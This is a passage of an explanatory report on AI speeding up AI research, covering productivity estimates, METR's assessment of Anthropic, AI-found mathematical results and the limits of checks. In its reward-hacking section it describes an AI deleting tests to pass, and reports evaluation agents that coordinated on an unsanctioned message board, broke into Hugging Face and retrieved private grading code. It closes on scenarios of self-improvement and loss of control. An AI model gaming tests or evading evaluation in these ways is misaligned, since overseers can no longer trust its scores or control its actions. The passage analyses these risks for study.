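gain in researcher output = (gain in code output)^0.5

so eight times as much code makes a researcher about 2.8 times as productive. The answer might seem to depend heavily on whether extra code can make up for a shortage of other work, such as thinking and reading results. It hardly does, because researchers would adjust how they spend their time. If code is a poor substitute, they would move most of their time to the other work, and would produce eight times as much code only if AI made coding about 23 times as fast. Their overall gain would be 2.75-fold. If code is a good substitute, they would code for most of the day, AI would have to make coding only about five times as fast, and the overall gain would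 be 2.9-fold. Allowing for wordier code, and for AI giving less help with the code that matters most, brings the estimate down to about 2. Kwa settles on roughly 2.5.

The estimate is this stable only for figures near eight. For a 45-fold increase, the same equations and range of assumptions give results from 3.7 to 12, so the newer, more striking figure is less informative about researchers' productivity than the older one.

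### Self-reports and controlled trials

In a March 2026 poll, 130 people on Anthropic's research teams estimated how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than they would have without AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. The median estimate was a fourfold gain, but Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower.

METR (2026) found serious faults in an earlier staff survey that Anthropic used in its February 2026 risk report. It criticised the sample size, the coarse answer options and the framing of the questions, and noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. Anthropic could fix all of these. METR also pointed out that people are bad at judging how much AI helps them, which would be harder to fix.

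The best evidence that developers misjudge AI's effect on their speed is METR's 2025 trial, in which experienced open-source developers completed tasks, each randomly assigned to be done with or without AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, but the developers thought it had made them about 20% faster. The slowdown figure is out of date because it comes from early-2025 tools, and it covers only one setting. The developers' misjudgment is still a reason to distrust polls about AI speedups, although Kwa attributes part of it to inexperience with AI, which isn't a problem for Anthropic's staff.

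METR tried to repeat the trial with newer tools, but many developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. METR says this probably biases the measured speedup downwards, in a statement reproduced in Conffab's *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, and it couldn't reliably time people who ran several agents at once. These problems made the most rigorous method unreliable as the tools improved. The refusals suggest that developers value AI highly, but the developers AI slowed down in 2025 also thought it had sped them up.

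The wording of the question also affects the estimates. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, it asked how much more value they created with AI, rather than how long the same tasks would have taken without it. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard in ten minutes that would take a day by hand, but this enormous gain in speed adds little value if the dashboard is barely useful. This may be partly why the workers' estimates of 1.4 to 2 times were well below those at Anthropic.

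### The share of research that AI leads

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI R&D in August, up from under 1% in February.

A Chinese-language report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), describes how Anthropic measured AI's role in its internal AI research and development. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents for July, and sorted them into 378 detailed categories. Claude investigated how people and AI carry out each kind of task. A separate Claude model then rated each kind on a scale from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, with no human involvement. At AL4, AI does most of a task from a high-level request while people only supervise. None of the work reached AL5, but AI was at least a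 collaborator in over 90% of it.

One weakness is that Claude rated its own contribution, and a second copy of Claude might share the first one's misjudgments. The index can also exaggerate a change. If Claude's role in many tasks grew from just short of leading to just past it, the share would jump although the work had changed little. The share also doesn't translate directly into speed. By Amdahl's law, if 26% of the work took no time and the rest took as long as before, the whole would go only 1.35 times as fast. AI also speeds up tasks that people lead, so the true gain could be higher, but the index can't measure it.

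Leading a task is also different from deciding which tasks are worth doing. In Anthropic's test of research judgment, Mythos Preview won 64% of the comparisons where the researcher had chosen badly, but models won only about 20% of those where the researcher had chosen well. If all research decisions were of these two kinds, Claude would win more than half of them only if researchers chose badly over two-thirds of the time, and presumably they do much better than that. The 64% also comes from only 129 comparisons, so chance alone could move it by about eight points either way. The test suggests that people still chose research directions better than AI in April 2026, though later models may have narrowed the gap.

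### Time horizons and the Epoch index

Tests of AI models measure progress in what the models can do, so it doesn't have to be inferred from research activity, but they can't show what caused that progress. METR's time horizon is the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a model completes about half the time. Anthropic gives horizons of about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024, an hour and a half for Claude Sonnet 3.7 a year later, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 a year after that. It also reports that the time it takes for AI models' horizons to double has fallen from about seven months to four. Those three Claude models alone don't show this acceleration, since the horizon grew about 22-fold in the first year and eightfold in the second.

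The measure has also become very imprecise for the best models. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6, which covers more than a year of progress at one doubling every four months. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the test contains few very long tasks and that the best models have nearly saturated it. For the stronger Mythos Preview, METR could only establish that the horizon was at least 16 hours.

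The Epoch Capabilities Index is less affected by this problem because it combines many benchmarks, some much harder than others. Epoch AI, which produces the index, examined four measures of progress since 2023 and found strong evidence of acceleration in three, including the index and METR's time horizons. Two straight lines fitted best, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as ordinary models.

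Coding agents were still weak when the first reasoning models appeared in 2024, so AI's help with research probably doesn't explain that acceleration. A steeper curve therefore can't show that AI is speeding up its own development without evidence about what happened inside a company.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) combines both kinds of evidence. METR staff, equivalent to about 2.5 full-time employees, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, finishing in late October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the analysis.

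Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that METR kept sole control of its methods and conclusions and got more access than it expected. Anthropic could still decline individual requests. METR worked from records and interviews and did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. METR found that the scores of successive models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR included models Anthropic never released, and dated them by the day most employees could use them.

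That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, so it makes the result look firmer than it is. Points on the index, like Elo points in chess, have no natural size, so METR had to assume how the difficulty of tasks is distributed. Other assumptions, most of which fit the data about equally well, give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities, which would exaggerate the later rise, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies.

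In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) notes that data from the public models alone could reflect a single jump when Mythos appeared, with no lasting change in pace. Adding the newer unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9 and made that explanation hard to believe. There could still have been both a jump and a lasting speedup. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before also fits quite well. In that case, part of the measured doubling came from one unusually good model and won't necessarily recur.

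METR's overall judgment also drew on evidence it could not publish. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though they would not have been surprised by a speedup near 1.3x or 3x. The judgment doesn't cover messier work, where success is harder to score.

#### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, but it was much less sure of AI's role. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, and thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff had no consensus. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to code and now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

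If progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, Anthropic would be improving its models at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI. AI then multiplies the pace by about 1.7, rather than 2. This makes it harder to tell whether Anthropic has reached a threshold in its safety policy, which concerns a doubling of progress that is plausibly due to AI. In its October filing, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reads METR's findings as showing that Anthropic has already crossed it, but Cotra didn't work on the assessment and hasn't seen the redacted evidence.

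In a comment on the assessment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the pseudonymous LessWrong writer nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic may have benefited from large-scale reasoning training later than OpenAI did. OpenAI's models also began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's models sped up by a similar amount, but not until late 2025. The frontier is not moving four times as fast as it originally did, as it should be if AI assistance had caused a new acceleration on top of the one from reasoning.

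This is a serious objection, and it would also explain why the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers. It fits METR's view that other factors mattered in late 2025. But anyone who raises it has to explain why progress stayed fast through October 2026, and METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of that are redacted. The published graph can't settle this, because either a new training method or a growing contribution from AI could produce a steeper line for a year.

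#### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential details that might speed up its rivals. METR was free to state its main conclusions and to list the kinds of important evidence it had to leave out. METR also warned that much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, so even the full version might not persuade every reader.

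Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. That is a real danger if the methods work as well as METR's estimate implies. But the redactions leave outsiders relying heavily on METR's judgment about the most important questions. For example, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks, so outsiders can't compare it with the arguments about compute and experiments.

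What Anthropic leaves out of its public reports can affect the conclusion. Anthropic said in its public risk report of August 2026 that it did not yet believe its research was going twice as fast as it would without AI (Benzinga, 2026). Brinsa reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and thought this was more likely too high than too low, but still considered a figure above two plausible. METR used figures from that version to calculate that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

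### Why a large gain in coding yields a smaller gain in progress

In informal Slack polls in October, Anthropic's staff rated themselves about 12 times faster at their own work with the best internal model. METR treated the polls, in which people voted with emoji, as very loose evidence. Even if staff were 12 times faster and produced 45 times as much code, progress could still have only doubled, because a gain in coding shrinks at each stage between writing code and producing a better model.

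Researchers do more than write code, so their total output rises less than their code output. They also need compute to test their ideas. To allow for this, Kwa uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

research speedup = (gain in research labour)^0.55 × (gain in compute)^0.45

With the same compute, researchers who are 2.8 times as productive speed up research by a factor of about 1.8, and they would need to be 3.5 times as productive to double its speed. Finally, better algorithms account for only part of the progress in AI. The rest comes from larger training runs, which don't grow faster just because researchers have more ideas, as Cotra points out. The table applies these steps to Anthropic's code figures, assuming that algorithms and training compute each used to account for half of the progress.

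| Stage | Second quarter of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Code per engineer | 8 times | 45 times |
| Output per researcher, if half the job was coding | 2.8 times | 6.7 times |
| Pace of research on algorithms, with the same compute | 1.8 times | 2.8 times |
| Pace of overall progress | 1.4 times | 1.9 times |

The last figure matches METR's 1.9 mostly by luck. Counting every new line of code as being as valuable as an old one surely overstates the speedup, while leaving out AI's help with anything besides coding understates it. Using the full range of 3.7 to 12 for researchers' output gives an overall pace of about 1.5 to 2.5 times the old one.

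The table also leaves out the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Cotra includes it and works backwards from METR's doubling. If AI caused the doubling, algorithms must be improving two to three times as fast as before. If labour and compute matter about equally in that research, the researchers must be four to nine times as productive. Faster research also uses up the easier improvements sooner, so Cotra roughly estimates that researchers are now ten times as productive, close to the 12-fold figure from the Slack polls. On this account, AI has to help researchers more and more to keep progress at twice its old rate.

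## Solutions found before anyone understands them

Researchers who get ten times as much done with AI have less time to study each result. An AI can then give a correct answer that nobody can explain. It can also solve a problem exactly as written before its designers notice that they specified the wrong one. An unexplained answer stays correct while people work out why, but a solution to the wrong problem does more damage the longer people build on it.

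### Intellectual debt

In *Intellectual Debt*, the law and technology scholar Jonathan Zittrain (2022) uses the title phrase for what builds up when people rely on answers that work without knowing why they work. His main example is aspirin. Chemists discovered it in 1897, and people benefited from it long before an explanation of how it works came in 1995. That explanation gave researchers leads for finding better painkillers without relying on trial and error.

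Drug companies still often test substances first and look for explanations later. According to its leaflet, modafinil, a drug that keeps people awake, works by an unknown mechanism. Zittrain argues that machine learning brings this method to many other fields, because a trained model can predict accurately without producing any theory. He doesn't object to every use of solutions that nobody yet understands, and thinks only a pedant would refuse a life-saving drug because nobody knew how it worked.

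When people don't know why an answer works, they can't predict where it will fail. Students at MIT altered a photo of a cat so slightly that it looked the same to a person, but Google's image classifier labeled it guacamole with complete confidence. The classifier had been very accurate on ordinary photos, so its record didn't reveal the weakness. With a theory, people also know that something is wrong when its predictions start to fail.

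Separate debts can also interact. In 2011, two Amazon booksellers used simple rules to price the same book about flies. One set its price at 99.83% of the other's, and the other charged 127.059% of the first one's price. Each rule made sense alone, but together they raised both prices by about 27% a round. At that rate, a $100 book passes $1.7 million in 41 rounds. The cheaper copy cost about that much when a biologist noticed it.

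Both rules were easy to understand, so understanding every part isn't enough. The number of possible drug interactions grows much faster than the number of drugs. Ten drugs make 45 pairs and 1,013 combinations of two or more, while 20 make 190 pairs and over a million combinations. The same arithmetic applies to changes in an AI system. Karpathy tested his agent's 20 or so improvements together, which was the right way to measure the total gain but would not show which two changes might interfere with each other in a different model.

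Zittrain worries most that fewer people will look for the missing explanations. Companies hold much of the data and may be satisfied with answers that lack theory. If funders also reward answers alone, academics have less reason to explain them. He proposes a public "balance sheet" that records where people rely on unexplained answers, so that researchers know which explanations are most urgent.

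### The Jacobian conjecture

In mathematics, people can confirm a result before they understand it, so they can measure how long an explanation takes. Panidapu's *A New Consciousness of Mathematics* describes three stages identified by the mathematician Terence Tao: generating a proof, verifying it and digesting it. AI and proof-checking software speed up the first two. Tao calls digestion, which turns a proof into understanding, "subjective and human-paced".

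The Jacobian conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which use only addition and multiplication to turn, say, three numbers into three others. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches or squeezes space near each point. If the determinant isn't zero at a point, the map is reversible near that point, because nearby inputs give different outputs. According to the conjecture, a map whose determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere must be reversible as a whole, so that no two inputs share an output.

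On 20 July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on social media that the conjecture was false, in the offhand post that gives Monash Lens' *'hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx'* its title. Another mathematician, Akhil Mathew, had prompted the question, and Anthropic's model Claude Fable had done work that led to this map:

F₁ = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

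F₂ = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

F₃ = 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, yet anyone can confirm by hand that the inputs (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all give (−1/4, 0, 0). Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) checked the map with the proof-checking program Isabelle in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, an entry dated the day of the announcement.

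Finding the map was far harder than checking it. For a map of this degree, the determinant could contain about 1,300 non-constant terms, all of which must cancel, but the three polynomials together have at most 360 coefficients to adjust. Tao therefore thought a brute-force search was highly unlikely to find such a map.

Tao published an explanation the next day, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026). It reworks a geometric account that had emerged after the announcement, and goes roughly as follows:

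1. Multiply a linear polynomial L by a quadratic polynomial Q to get a cubic. A typical cubic has three linear factors, and any of them could have been L. Three different pairs therefore give the same cubic, so the multiplication isn't reversible as a whole.
2. Require that L and Q have no root in common, and fix their relative scale. A slight change to the cubic then moves its roots only slightly, so it stays clear which root belongs to L. The multiplication is therefore reversible near every point.
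3. Keep only the pairs whose product lies in a carefully chosen three-dimensional slice of the space of cubics. These pairs turn out to form ordinary three-dimensional space, in disguised coordinates. Writing the multiplication in ordinary coordinates gives the counterexample.

The first two steps make the result look almost natural. Tao could verify the third by algebra, but wrote that he had no "completely satisfactory geometric explanation" for it. *Jacobian Conjecture*, by Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen, explains why the map contains the particular products of x, y and z that it does, but leaves their coefficients as an open problem.

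So people took a day to understand most of the solution, and they still don't understand some of it. They had help from AI, since Tao used a chatbot to discuss the problem and confirm several calculations.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis is a much longer argument. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, a puzzle about whether a set of switches can be arranged to satisfy every rule in a list. Each rule names three switches and a position for each, and is satisfied if at least one of them is in its named position. With n switches there are 2^n settings to try. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed that the time needed grows exponentially with n whatever the method, and is always at least about 2^(cn) for some fixed c above zero.

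On 26 October 2026 OpenAI published a method whose running time grows roughly like

2^(n log log n / √log n)

The exponent still rises with n, but more slowly than any fixed multiple of n, so the hypothesis is false. The proof came with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Anthropic then released its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). An internal Claude model had found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input, and Anthropic's researchers worked with Claude to improve the presentation.

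Impagliazzo found the first version of the proof that OpenAI sent him completely unreadable, according to 许's *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设* (2026). He, Paturi and the computer scientist Ryan Williams prepared a clearer version before the release. Two days after the release, Lance Fortnow recommended a simpler proof by Ryan O'Donnell in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity. Shiva Kintali had posted another. Both gave up some of the original algorithm's speed to make the argument easier to follow. Less than four weeks after the release, Siggy, a blogger with a PhD in physics, outlined the argument for general readers in *The disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis* (2026).

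Judged by human understanding, the work has barely begun. Impagliazzo's team plans to produce a proof that people can read in full, and to hold an online review meeting before the end of 2026 and an in-person meeting in 2027. Hexagon, the site that hosts Anthropic's paper, labels human understanding of the paper as "some parts".

Understanding a result also includes knowing what it is good for. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated how large a puzzle must be before the new method improves on trying every setting. For the version that achieves the main result, the puzzle must have at least 2^131,071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. OpenAI's paper doesn't state this number. The refutation is a major theoretical result, but the algorithm doesn't help with any puzzle that people could write down.

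### Who has to explain the result

These two results attracted some of the best people in their fields, but most results won't. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released work on 372 open problems at once. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that OpenAI counted 63% of them as fully solved and that each result took about three hours of computing on average. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, wrote the day after the release that almost no human had yet understood any of the proofs.

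One of them proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards for years. She described a key construction as "some alien craziness" and found the paper impossible to read without AI, but thought there was a lot to learn from it. When she asked OpenAI's model Astra what one part of the proof established, Astra pieced together an answer from claims scattered throughout the paper.

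Human proofs can be hard to read too. In *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), Fortnow recalls spending many hours as a student in 1985 on a handwritten proof of what became a famous lemma. He had checked every step when his adviser stopped him and asked for the intuition. "I had nothing," he writes. He only really understood the lemma years later, after he and a colleague had written a different proof. The gap between checking a proof and understanding it therefore predates AI, though Fortnow had only one manuscript to work through and could eventually have asked its author.

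Mathematicians disagree about who should explain AI-generated results. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, OpenAI calls its manuscripts "raw research data" and asks outside experts to be "shepherds" who organise groups to understand them. Huiberts, in *Community and Company*, objects that anyone who proves a theorem should at least tell the field which steps are new and which are already well known. Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, argues that the real product of mathematics is human understanding and that theorems are only its residue. If Collas is right, OpenAI has automated the quicker part of mathematics and still relies on volunteers to understand the results.

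Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song divided the work differently in a paper on minimum spanning trees, posted on 23 November 2026. A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the smallest total weight that connects every point in a network. The paper gives a deterministic linear-time algorithm for finding one, which researchers had sought for decades. According to Aaronson's post *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026), the three wrote that GPT-6.2 Astra had generated the main ideas entirely, and that their own part was to verify, simplify and clarify them. Readers therefore got an explanation along with the result.

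STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, now requires something similar. Its programme committee says in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Authors and reviewers may use AI, but each submission to the 2027 conference needs a video in which an author explains the work. Nobody may submit more than five papers, and submissions are public and carry their authors' names. Even with these rules, the conference's public list showed 1,665 submissions in November 2026, about twice as many as in each of the previous two years.

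*How Will We Judge?* (Fortnow, 2026) quotes a statement by theory faculty that applies the same idea to hiring. The statement recommends considering at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards and testing more thoroughly how well the candidate understands them, for example in a talk at a blackboard. A blackboard talk is a harder test than a video because listeners can interrupt with questions the speaker hasn't prepared for. Both measures give researchers a reason to reduce intellectual debt, but neither applies inside an AI company, where engineers can use a result without presenting it to anyone.

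### Solving the wrong problem

The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis is also a harmless example of how a problem as written can differ from what people care about. The hypothesis concerns inputs that grow without limit, so a method that helps only with impossibly large inputs still refutes it. Theorists chose that definition knowingly, but a designer who writes a scoring rule for an AI may not know what the rule leaves out.

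Reward hacking is getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the score. Suppose a company rewards an AI for reducing the number of failed tests in a program. The AI could bring that number to zero by repairing the program or by deleting the tests. If it deletes the tests, it meets the goal as written but leaves the program broken, and the designers learn that they should have specified the goal differently.

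A much more elaborate case occurred in July 2026, during an OpenAI evaluation of AI agents' hacking skill. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) reports that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents communicated through an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them joined a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Their main motive seemed to be learning how OpenAI scored the evaluation. Five agents also changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code, according to an OpenAI statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (November 2026).

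An AI that games a test once produces one misleading score. The harm is greater in a loop that reuses its own results, because the loop copies whatever scored well. A flawed test therefore selects for AIs that exploit its loopholes, even if nobody designed them to do so. Suppose 1% of the versions in a population exploit a flaw in the test, and their higher scores earn them 1.5 times as many offspring as the others. They make up about 10% of the population after six rounds and 57% after 12.

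Later improvements also depend on the flawed version. Designers who discover the flaw after 12 rounds can return to an earlier version, but they may have to discard everything built since. The flaw can also spread to the test when AI systems write the practice tasks or judge the answers, as with the judge that became increasingly lenient in the self-play study that Chen and colleagues describe.

A loop does give designers repeated chances to catch such problems. They can keep some tests outside the loop, change the tests between rounds, and check whether gains carry over to a new setting. In Anthropic's April 2026 project on supervising stronger models, a trial at production scale showed that the agents' excellent result didn't transfer cleanly. These precautions work only if the tests outside the loop measure something the tests inside it miss. Designers who have misunderstood the problem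 may make the same mistake in both.

### How far to trust each kind of check

The table ranks the four main ways designers can check a change, from hardest to easiest for a bad change to pass.

| Check | What a pass shows | How a bad change can still pass | Where it applies in AI design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | A precise statement is true | The statement isn't what people meant | Circuits, exact algorithms |
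| Reproducible test | Others get the same effect when they repeat the measurement | Real use differs from the test | Speed of training code, small training experiments |
| Benchmark score | The system did well on a sample of tasks | Luck, training aimed at the benchmark, or loopholes in the scoring | Scaffolds, new models |
| Human judgement | An informed person approves | The person is rushed, mistaken or too trusting | Goals, written advice, choice of research direction |

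#### Formal proof

A proof checker such as Lean applies the same rules to every step, however long or confidently written the proof is, but a person still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the intended one. When OpenAI released its work on 372 problems, 42% came with a complete Lean proof, but Leech and colleagues noted four days later that nobody had yet confirmed the match. Szeider checked OpenAI's Lean statement for the Exponential Time Hypothesis and found that it correctly expresses the intended result, with a slightly weaker bound that still refutes the hypothesis. Checking the statement is much less work than reading the whole proof, which is a major advantage of formal methods.

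AI models can even do the job of comparing a formal proof with the printed one. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) quotes Anthropic's paper as saying that models, rather than a mechanical check, did this for its Lean proof. Lean can check a proof regardless of who wrote it, but the comparison relies on the models' judgement, and copies of one model are likely to overlook the same things.

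Formalising a claim can also take a surprising amount of work. *Complexity and Lean* (2026), another post on Computational Complexity, describes a short calculation that obviously runs in a reasonable time. A person would accept this without comment, but a formal proof has to establish it from the basic operations of an idealised computer. The post used this example to explain why OpenAI's proof about computation with very little memory had no Lean version. However, OpenAI had released one before the post appeared, so the effort required is becoming less of an obstacle.

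Outside a few areas such as circuits, nobody can write the important claims in AI design as theorems. This is the field's lasting obstacle, and a Gödel machine would face it too. For example, there is no formal statement of "this model gives better medical advice", so a faster theorem prover wouldn't help.

#### Tests, scores and judgement

A reproducible test is the best check available for many changes that make AI cheaper. Anyone with the same chips can time a piece of training code before and after an edit. The test works even better alongside a proof that the edited code gives the same output. The AI then can't gain speed by skipping part of the work, and the timing only has to measure the saving.

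A change to the training recipe is harder to assess because it is supposed to alter the model's behaviour. Developers can't afford to train a frontier model repeatedly to rule out luck, so they have to predict full-scale results from small experiments. They then check whether the finished model is better using benchmarks, which cover only a sample of what people will ask it to do.

Human judgement comes last because it is slow, inconsistent and easily misled. In a METR study, for example, developers thought AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down. But only judgement can establish that a problem was the wrong one to solve, because proofs, tests and benchmarks only check solutions to a problem that has already been chosen. People therefore need to review the goals and scoring rules, even if software checks everything that follows from them.

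Finding solutions before understanding them is awkward for self-improvement. The changes that can be checked most rigorously, such as a faster routine or a smaller circuit, mostly make the same AI cheaper to run. Changes that might give an AI different goals or habits have to be checked with benchmarks and judgement. A company that automated the work it could check most easily would still have to leave the decisions that are hardest to check to its staff, who would have more of them to make.

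### The steam engine objection

People have often used tools long before anyone could explain how they worked. Thomas Newcomen built a working steam engine in 1712, and steam engines pumped water out of mines for over a century before Sadi Carnot's founding work on thermodynamics appeared in 1824. Carnot was trying to explain these engines, so insisting on the theory first might have delayed both. Aspirin's history supports the same conclusion. On this view, intellectual debt is a normal stage of progress, and AI's unexplained results will lead to new science in the same way.

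The 2026 cases partly support this. Mathematicians learned something from the Jacobian counterexample that they probably wouldn't have looked for without it. Aaronson expects people to find many new uses for the ideas in OpenAI's October papers once they understand them. AI also makes the explaining faster. Tao and Moshkovitz both used it for this, and Fortnow recommends that readers ask an AI for help when they get stuck in a proof.

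But an aspirin tablet in 1990 contained the same active molecule as one in 1900, so 90 years of experience applied to it directly. Steam engines did change, but slowly, and engineers designed each change themselves. A self-improving tool may change before people have finished studying it, and then their experience applies to a version that is no longer in use. A rough measure of the problem is

versions behind = time to understand one version ÷ generation time

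If people need three months to understand a version and a new one appears every month, three more will have appeared by the time they finish, even if they skip some versions and study only the latest. If a new version appears every week, they will be 13 versions behind. The size of this gap is a poor guide to danger on its own, because a small change to a scaffold might not matter. Whether the gap keeps growing matters more.

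AI can speed up both making a new version of a tool and understanding it. If it speeds up both equally, people stay the same number of versions behind, but if improvement speeds up more than explanation, they fall further and further behind. That growing loss of understanding is what defines a super-watershed. The steam engine objection therefore depends on whether explanation can keep up with improvement, which can't be judged from the history of slower tools.

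Recent work on matrix multiplication shows how short the time can be. Multiplying two n×n matrices takes roughly n^ω steps, and researchers have tried for decades to find the smallest possible ω. Bill Gasarch, who writes Computational Complexity with Fortnow, dates the latest results in *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026). Google DeepMind brought ω below 2.37117 in August 2026, and OpenAI brought it to 2.25 in October. Gasarch had planned to suspect that 2.25 was the final answer if nobody improved on it for "a long time", by which he meant perhaps 23 or 35 days. In November OpenAI proved that 2.25 is the smallest possible ω for methods built from ordinary arithmetic operations. Gasarch had not considered that such a proof might appear.

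The speed did no harm here, because a theorem stays the same after publication and mathematicians can spend years studying it. An AI company that finds a better training method has a commercial reason to use it immediately in its next model. It may also keep the method secret, so nobody outside the company can provide the kind of explanation that O'Donnell and Kintali provided in two days. The mathematical cases are therefore probably close to the best that can be expected, because the problems were famous, the results were public and many experts had time to study them.

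People could also rely on AI to understand a solution and summarize it for them. That would be reasonable if they had a reliable way to check the summary, but they can't check an explanation with a proof or a stopwatch. The model that proposed a change might also write the persuasive account of why it is safe. Zittrain also discusses the philosopher David Weinberger's suggestion that some things in nature may be predictable with enough computing power yet too complicated for any theory people could grasp. If some improvements to AI are like that, more time wouldn't produce an explanation, and people would have to decide whether to use them without one.

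## What unchecked acceleration could look like, and why it is feared

People who think AI could improve faster than its makers can follow disagree mainly about how much of the research people would still direct and how soon the rest of the world would feel the effects.

### Anthropic's three futures

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes three possible futures. In the first, progress stalls, perhaps because more compute and data don't produce good research judgement, or because the supply of chips and electricity can't grow fast enough. Researchers might then need a new idea to replace the Transformer, the design behind all current frontier models. Existing AI would still have large effects as it spread. In the first weeks of a programme to secure important software, Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities, and defenders now struggle more to patch flaws than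 to find them. Anthropic thinks a stall is unlikely because none of the capabilities it measures has levelled off yet.

In the second future, AI does most of the development work, but people still choose the research directions and judge the results. Each person can direct more work, until a company of 100 people does what would once have taken 10,000 or even 100,000. The same productivity could let an authoritarian government watch its whole population or tailor propaganda to each person. Anthropic thinks AI is probably heading toward this second future. Its own staff already have more code to review and more ideas to pursue than they can manage.

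In the third future, AI designs and trains its own successors. The pace of progress then depends on compute and efficiency, and people mostly oversee and check the work of a "virtual lab". In this future, Anthropic is least certain about alignment, which means getting AI systems to have the goals their makers intend. The models might solve alignment problems that people haven't, or be wise enough to stop if they can't. But the rare faults in today's models could also compound from one model to the next, becoming more frequent and harder to understand until people lose control. People might not have the tools to tell which was happening.

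A company could cross a super-watershed in either of the last two futures. If people choose research directions using results they can no longer check, they direct the work only in name.

### Years of progress in months

Chan and colleagues concentrate on full automation. Their account goes roughly as follows:

1. AI companies automate more and more of AI R&D, until AI can do the whole job.
2. A company with thousands of human researchers gains the equivalent of millions more, because it can run many copies of its AI in parallel.
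3. These AI researchers build better AI, which makes the workforce larger and more capable.
4. Within about 18 months, progress becomes ten times as fast. A year's worth of progress at the old pace then takes about five weeks.
5. Companies and governments use the resulting superhuman AI to develop new technologies and act in the world.

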